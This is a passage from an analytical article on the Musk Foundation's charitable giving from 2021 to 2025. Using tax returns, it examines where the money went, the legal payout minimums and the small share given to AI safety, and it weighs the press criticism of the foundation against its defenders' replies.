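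The four returns for 2021 to 2024 add up to $1.03 billion. Tronco cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly $1.4 billion for the same years, which is consistent with the returns only if it also includes 2025.

### The Foundation and Fidelity Charitable

Most of the money now goes to The Foundation, the Texas nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school. It has received more than $915 million since 2022, almost two-thirds of everything the Musk Foundation gave from 2021 to 2025. The school teaches primary and secondary pupils in Bastrop, outside Austin, focusing on science and engineering, and The Foundation plans to add a university.

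The two organisations share a post office box in Austin. Fortune (2023) named Jared Birchall, the Musk Foundation's secretary and treasurer, and Ronald Gong, who prepares its tax returns, among The Foundation's trustees.

Each grant to The Foundation has the same stated purpose, to support "school operations and programs". That purpose fits the Musk Foundation's education aim, and the returns show no connection to its AI aim. The school may well teach its pupils about AI, and a university could one day study AI safety.

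Fidelity Charitable received $116.1 million from 2022 to 2025. The returns list the purpose as support for "public charities", which could cover almost any charitable cause. Tronco reports that Musk has advisory control over the fund that received the 2025 money.

### Grants that could be mistaken for AI safety

Scroll Prize received $2.08 million in 2024. It runs the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest in which entrants use machine learning to read scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised nearly 2,000 years ago. The foundation listed the grant's purpose as "coding education", the same phrase it used for the Hack Foundation, a charity that supports teenage programmers.

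Neither the recipient's work nor the recorded purpose makes this an AI safety grant. It could arguably be called an AI development grant, since the contest's entrants train models to detect ink in scans. But the models are tools for recovering ancient texts, and the contest isn't meant to make AI systems safer.

The $1.5 million that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received in 2024 is harder to classify, because the filing gives its purpose only as "support research programs". MIT has AI safety researchers, including FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, so the money could have gone to such work. It could equally have gone to any other laboratory at the university, and no source connects it to Tegmark or to AI. Even if all of it paid for AI safety research, it would be 0.3% of the foundation's giving that year.

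A larger grant from 2021 has the same problem. Intellispect lists $10 million for "research programs" to an unnamed recipient in Austin. The most likely candidate is the University of Texas at Austin, which the foundation also funded in 2024. Nothing in the entry suggests a connection to AI, but if the money went to AI safety, the grant would be more than twice the size of the FLI grant.

The foundation also gives regularly to computing and robotics education. Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools, received $2.0 million in 2023 and $2.1 million in 2024. The charity Girls in Robotics received $10,000. These grants may help produce future AI researchers, but most science teaching may do the same, so counting them as AI safety grants would make that category meaningless.

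The grants in Memphis, Tennessee, are linked to AI by location, since Musk's AI company xAI runs its Colossus data centres there. According to Tronco, Regional One Health Foundation received $9.4 million in 2025 for patient care, and Slingshot Memphis, which measures how well anti-poverty programmes work, received $5.9 million. The 2024 return lists no recipient in Memphis or in neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI also operates.

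Together the two Memphis grants were nearly four times the size of the grant to FLI. They may improve xAI's standing with its neighbours and do a great deal of good for patients and poor families, but neither effect reduces the risks of AI. The location does not by itself show that the foundation meant to help xAI, because the foundation gave $55 million to St. Jude, another Memphis institution, two years before Musk founded the company.

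The foundation has a longer history of giving near Musk's businesses in southern Texas, where SpaceX launches rockets from a site near Brownsville. In 2023 it made at least 14 grants, totaling $6.9 million, to schools and charities in the region. Their proximity to the launch site does not make them grants for space exploration.

### How the payout rule shaped the totals

The foundation's giving rose so sharply partly because US law required it. The minimum a foundation must distribute each year depends on the size of its investments, and Musk's gifts of Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022 had made this foundation's investments very large. Grantable, another grants database, lists the amount due and the amount distributed for each year.

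| Year | Due for that year | Distributed during it | Still owed at the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $202.9 million | $160.1 million | About $41 million |
| 2022 | $353.8 million | $160.6 million | $234.4 million |
| 2023 | $424.0 million | $236.6 million | $421.8 million |
| 2024 | $446.2 million | $474.4 million | $393.6 million |

The 2024 return shows that the foundation had a record year for grants but still ended it with a shortfall. Its investments and cash averaged $9.05 billion over the year. After the standard deductions and the addition of $1 million for a grant that a recipient had returned, it had to distribute $446.2 million. It distributed $474.4 million, including a small amount for expenses.

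But the foundation still owed $421.8 million for 2023, and the tax form counts new payments towards the previous year first. That left only $52.6 million to count towards 2024. The foundation had to pay out the remaining $393.6 million for 2024 by the end of 2025.

This is why accounts of the same return can seem to contradict each other. Grantable calculates that the foundation paid out 106% of its minimum in 2024, which is correct for 2024 alone. Forbes, which Tronco cites, reviewed the return and reported that the foundation had fallen short of the minimum, which was true within the year but did not break the rule.

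In 2023 the foundation distributed just $2.2 million more than it needed to cover the required distributions left over from 2022. The nearly $400 million it distributed in 2025 also seems to have been just enough to cover what remained from 2024. Almost all of the requirement for 2025 therefore carried over into 2026. The foundation had about $16 billion in assets by the end of 2025, so that requirement is probably well over $500 million.

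The foundation also seems to leave some grants until the last day of the year. The 2024 return gives dates for only three of that year's grants, all of them 31 December.

A shortage of money therefore cannot explain the lack of AI safety grants. The Musk Foundation had to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2024, its 50 grants to recipients other than The Foundation and Fidelity Charitable came to $69.4 million, easily enough to cover a grant the size of FLI's. They included $5 million for affordable housing in Austin, $2.4 million for disaster relief in New Orleans and $1 million for an institute that promotes Roman culture.

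### The other four aims

The filings show little support for AI and at least one other of the Musk Foundation's five stated aims. The table matches each aim with its closest known grants from 2021 to 2024. The education row includes The Foundation and about $23 million for other science, computing and engineering programmes.

| Stated aim | Closest known grants | Amount | Share of all giving |
|---|---|---|---|
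| Science and engineering education | The Foundation, Khan Academy, Code.org and others | About $630 million | 61% |
| Renewable energy research and advocacy | XPRIZE, for a carbon-removal contest | $117.5 million | 11% |
| Pediatric research | St. Jude; a Seattle group that funds research on sudden infant death | $56.3 million | 5% |
| Safe artificial intelligence | FLI | $4.0 million | 0.4% |
| Human space exploration research and advocacy | None | $0 | 0% |

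Two of these matches are loose. Carbon removal is a climate cause, but it produces no energy, so it is not strictly a renewable energy cause. The grant to St. Jude's was for treatment as well as research.

The foundation has made no known grants for space exploration and only one for AI safety. Space exploration is the aim closest to SpaceX's business, and Musk may see no need for charity where he already has a company. The same explanation could apply to AI since 2023, when he founded xAI. The AI safety grant came before xAI, which fits this explanation, but a single grant is too little to establish a pattern.

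About a fifth of the money went to Fidelity Charitable, to recipients that the databases do not name, or to causes not listed on the foundation's website, such as disaster relief, hospitals and food banks. The list is therefore a poor guide to the foundation's giving, since it omits several causes that received millions and includes one that received nothing.

### The criticism

The Economist criticised the foundation in October 2026. Hindustan Times published what appears to be the English text, *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* (2026), whose headline contains its three main charges. La Nación's *La filantropía de Elon Musk, bajo la lupa* (2026) similarly criticises the foundation for paying out slowly and favouring organisations linked to Musk's businesses.

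The criticism that the Musk Foundation is opaque is partly right. Internazionale's translation contrasts the foundation with the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, which tell the public far more about their work. The Musk Foundation's tax returns name every direct recipient and the exact amount, but they give much less information about what the money is for, as the MIT entry shows, and none about where Fidelity Charitable sends it.

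The foundation gives roughly the legal minimum and tends to do so a year late. Its assets grew by $5.3 billion during 2024, about 11 times what it gave away. Most of that growth came from Tesla's share price, and many foundations keep their giving near the minimum so that they can last. The filings support criticism of how slowly the foundation gives, but they don't show that it broke the law.

The evidence for the third charge, that the giving is self-serving, has become stronger over time. A New York Times investigation in March 2024, which Fortune (2024) summarised, found that about half of the foundation's giving in 2021 and 2022 had ties to Musk, his employees or his businesses. The Foundation, a charity that teaches children, received 58% of the money in 2023, 78% in 2024 and more than three-quarters in 2025. Musk does not profit from these grants in the way he would from a payment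 to Tesla, but he chose to send most of the money to an organisation he founded.

The New York Times also listed promises that Musk had not kept, such as fixing the contaminated water supply in Flint, Michigan. But in January 2021 he pledged $100 million for a carbon-capture prize, as Inside Philanthropy notes, and by the end of 2024 the foundation had paid XPRIZE $117.5 million for carbon removal.

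None of these critics makes AI safety their main complaint. Their findings are relevant to AI safety mainly because they show where the foundation's money went instead.

### The replies

Two consecutive complete grant lists, covering $710.9 million, contain no identifiable AI safety grant. The foundation's website lists causes without promising any of them a particular share, so the foundation could fund AI safety heavily in one decade and ignore it in the next without breaking a commitment. However, a reader would reasonably expect a cause on such a short list of causes to receive regular support.

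The foundation's defenders can also argue that the donor-advised funds may have paid for AI safety work without any public record. This is a serious possibility, since most of the money for OpenAI went through such funds and the details became public only through a lawsuit.

The known grants to Fidelity Charitable from 2021 to 2024 total $96.1 million. Even if all of it had gone to AI safety, the cause's share of the foundation's giving in those years would still be just under 10%, up from 0.4%. There is no evidence that any of it did, and the foundation had no obvious reason to hide such grants, since it openly listed its grant to FLI.

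Musk's own, broader defence is that his companies do more for humanity than charity does, through Tesla's electric cars, SpaceX's rockets and public debate on X, his social network. Boykey Sidley (2026) discusses in *Crossed Wires* whether such ambitions count as philanthropy. Musk has also argued, in a remark Tronco quotes, that it is hard to give money away in a way that really does good.

The difficulty is real but a weak excuse in AI safety. FLI's 2015 research competition, which Musk paid for, attracted more good proposals than it could fund. Musk had therefore seen a working method for choosing AI safety grants six years before his foundation's giving began to rise sharply.

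The argument that companies do the most good may explain why Musk puts so little effort into the foundation, since someone who believes it has little reason to spend more than an hour a week on a charity. But a company's spending is still not a grant from the foundation, and the argument is weaker for AI than for electric cars. Selling a Tesla that replaces a petrol car directly cuts exhaust fumes, while selling a more capable xAI model does not in itself bring a comparable gain in safety and may add to the risks that FLI was founded to reduce.
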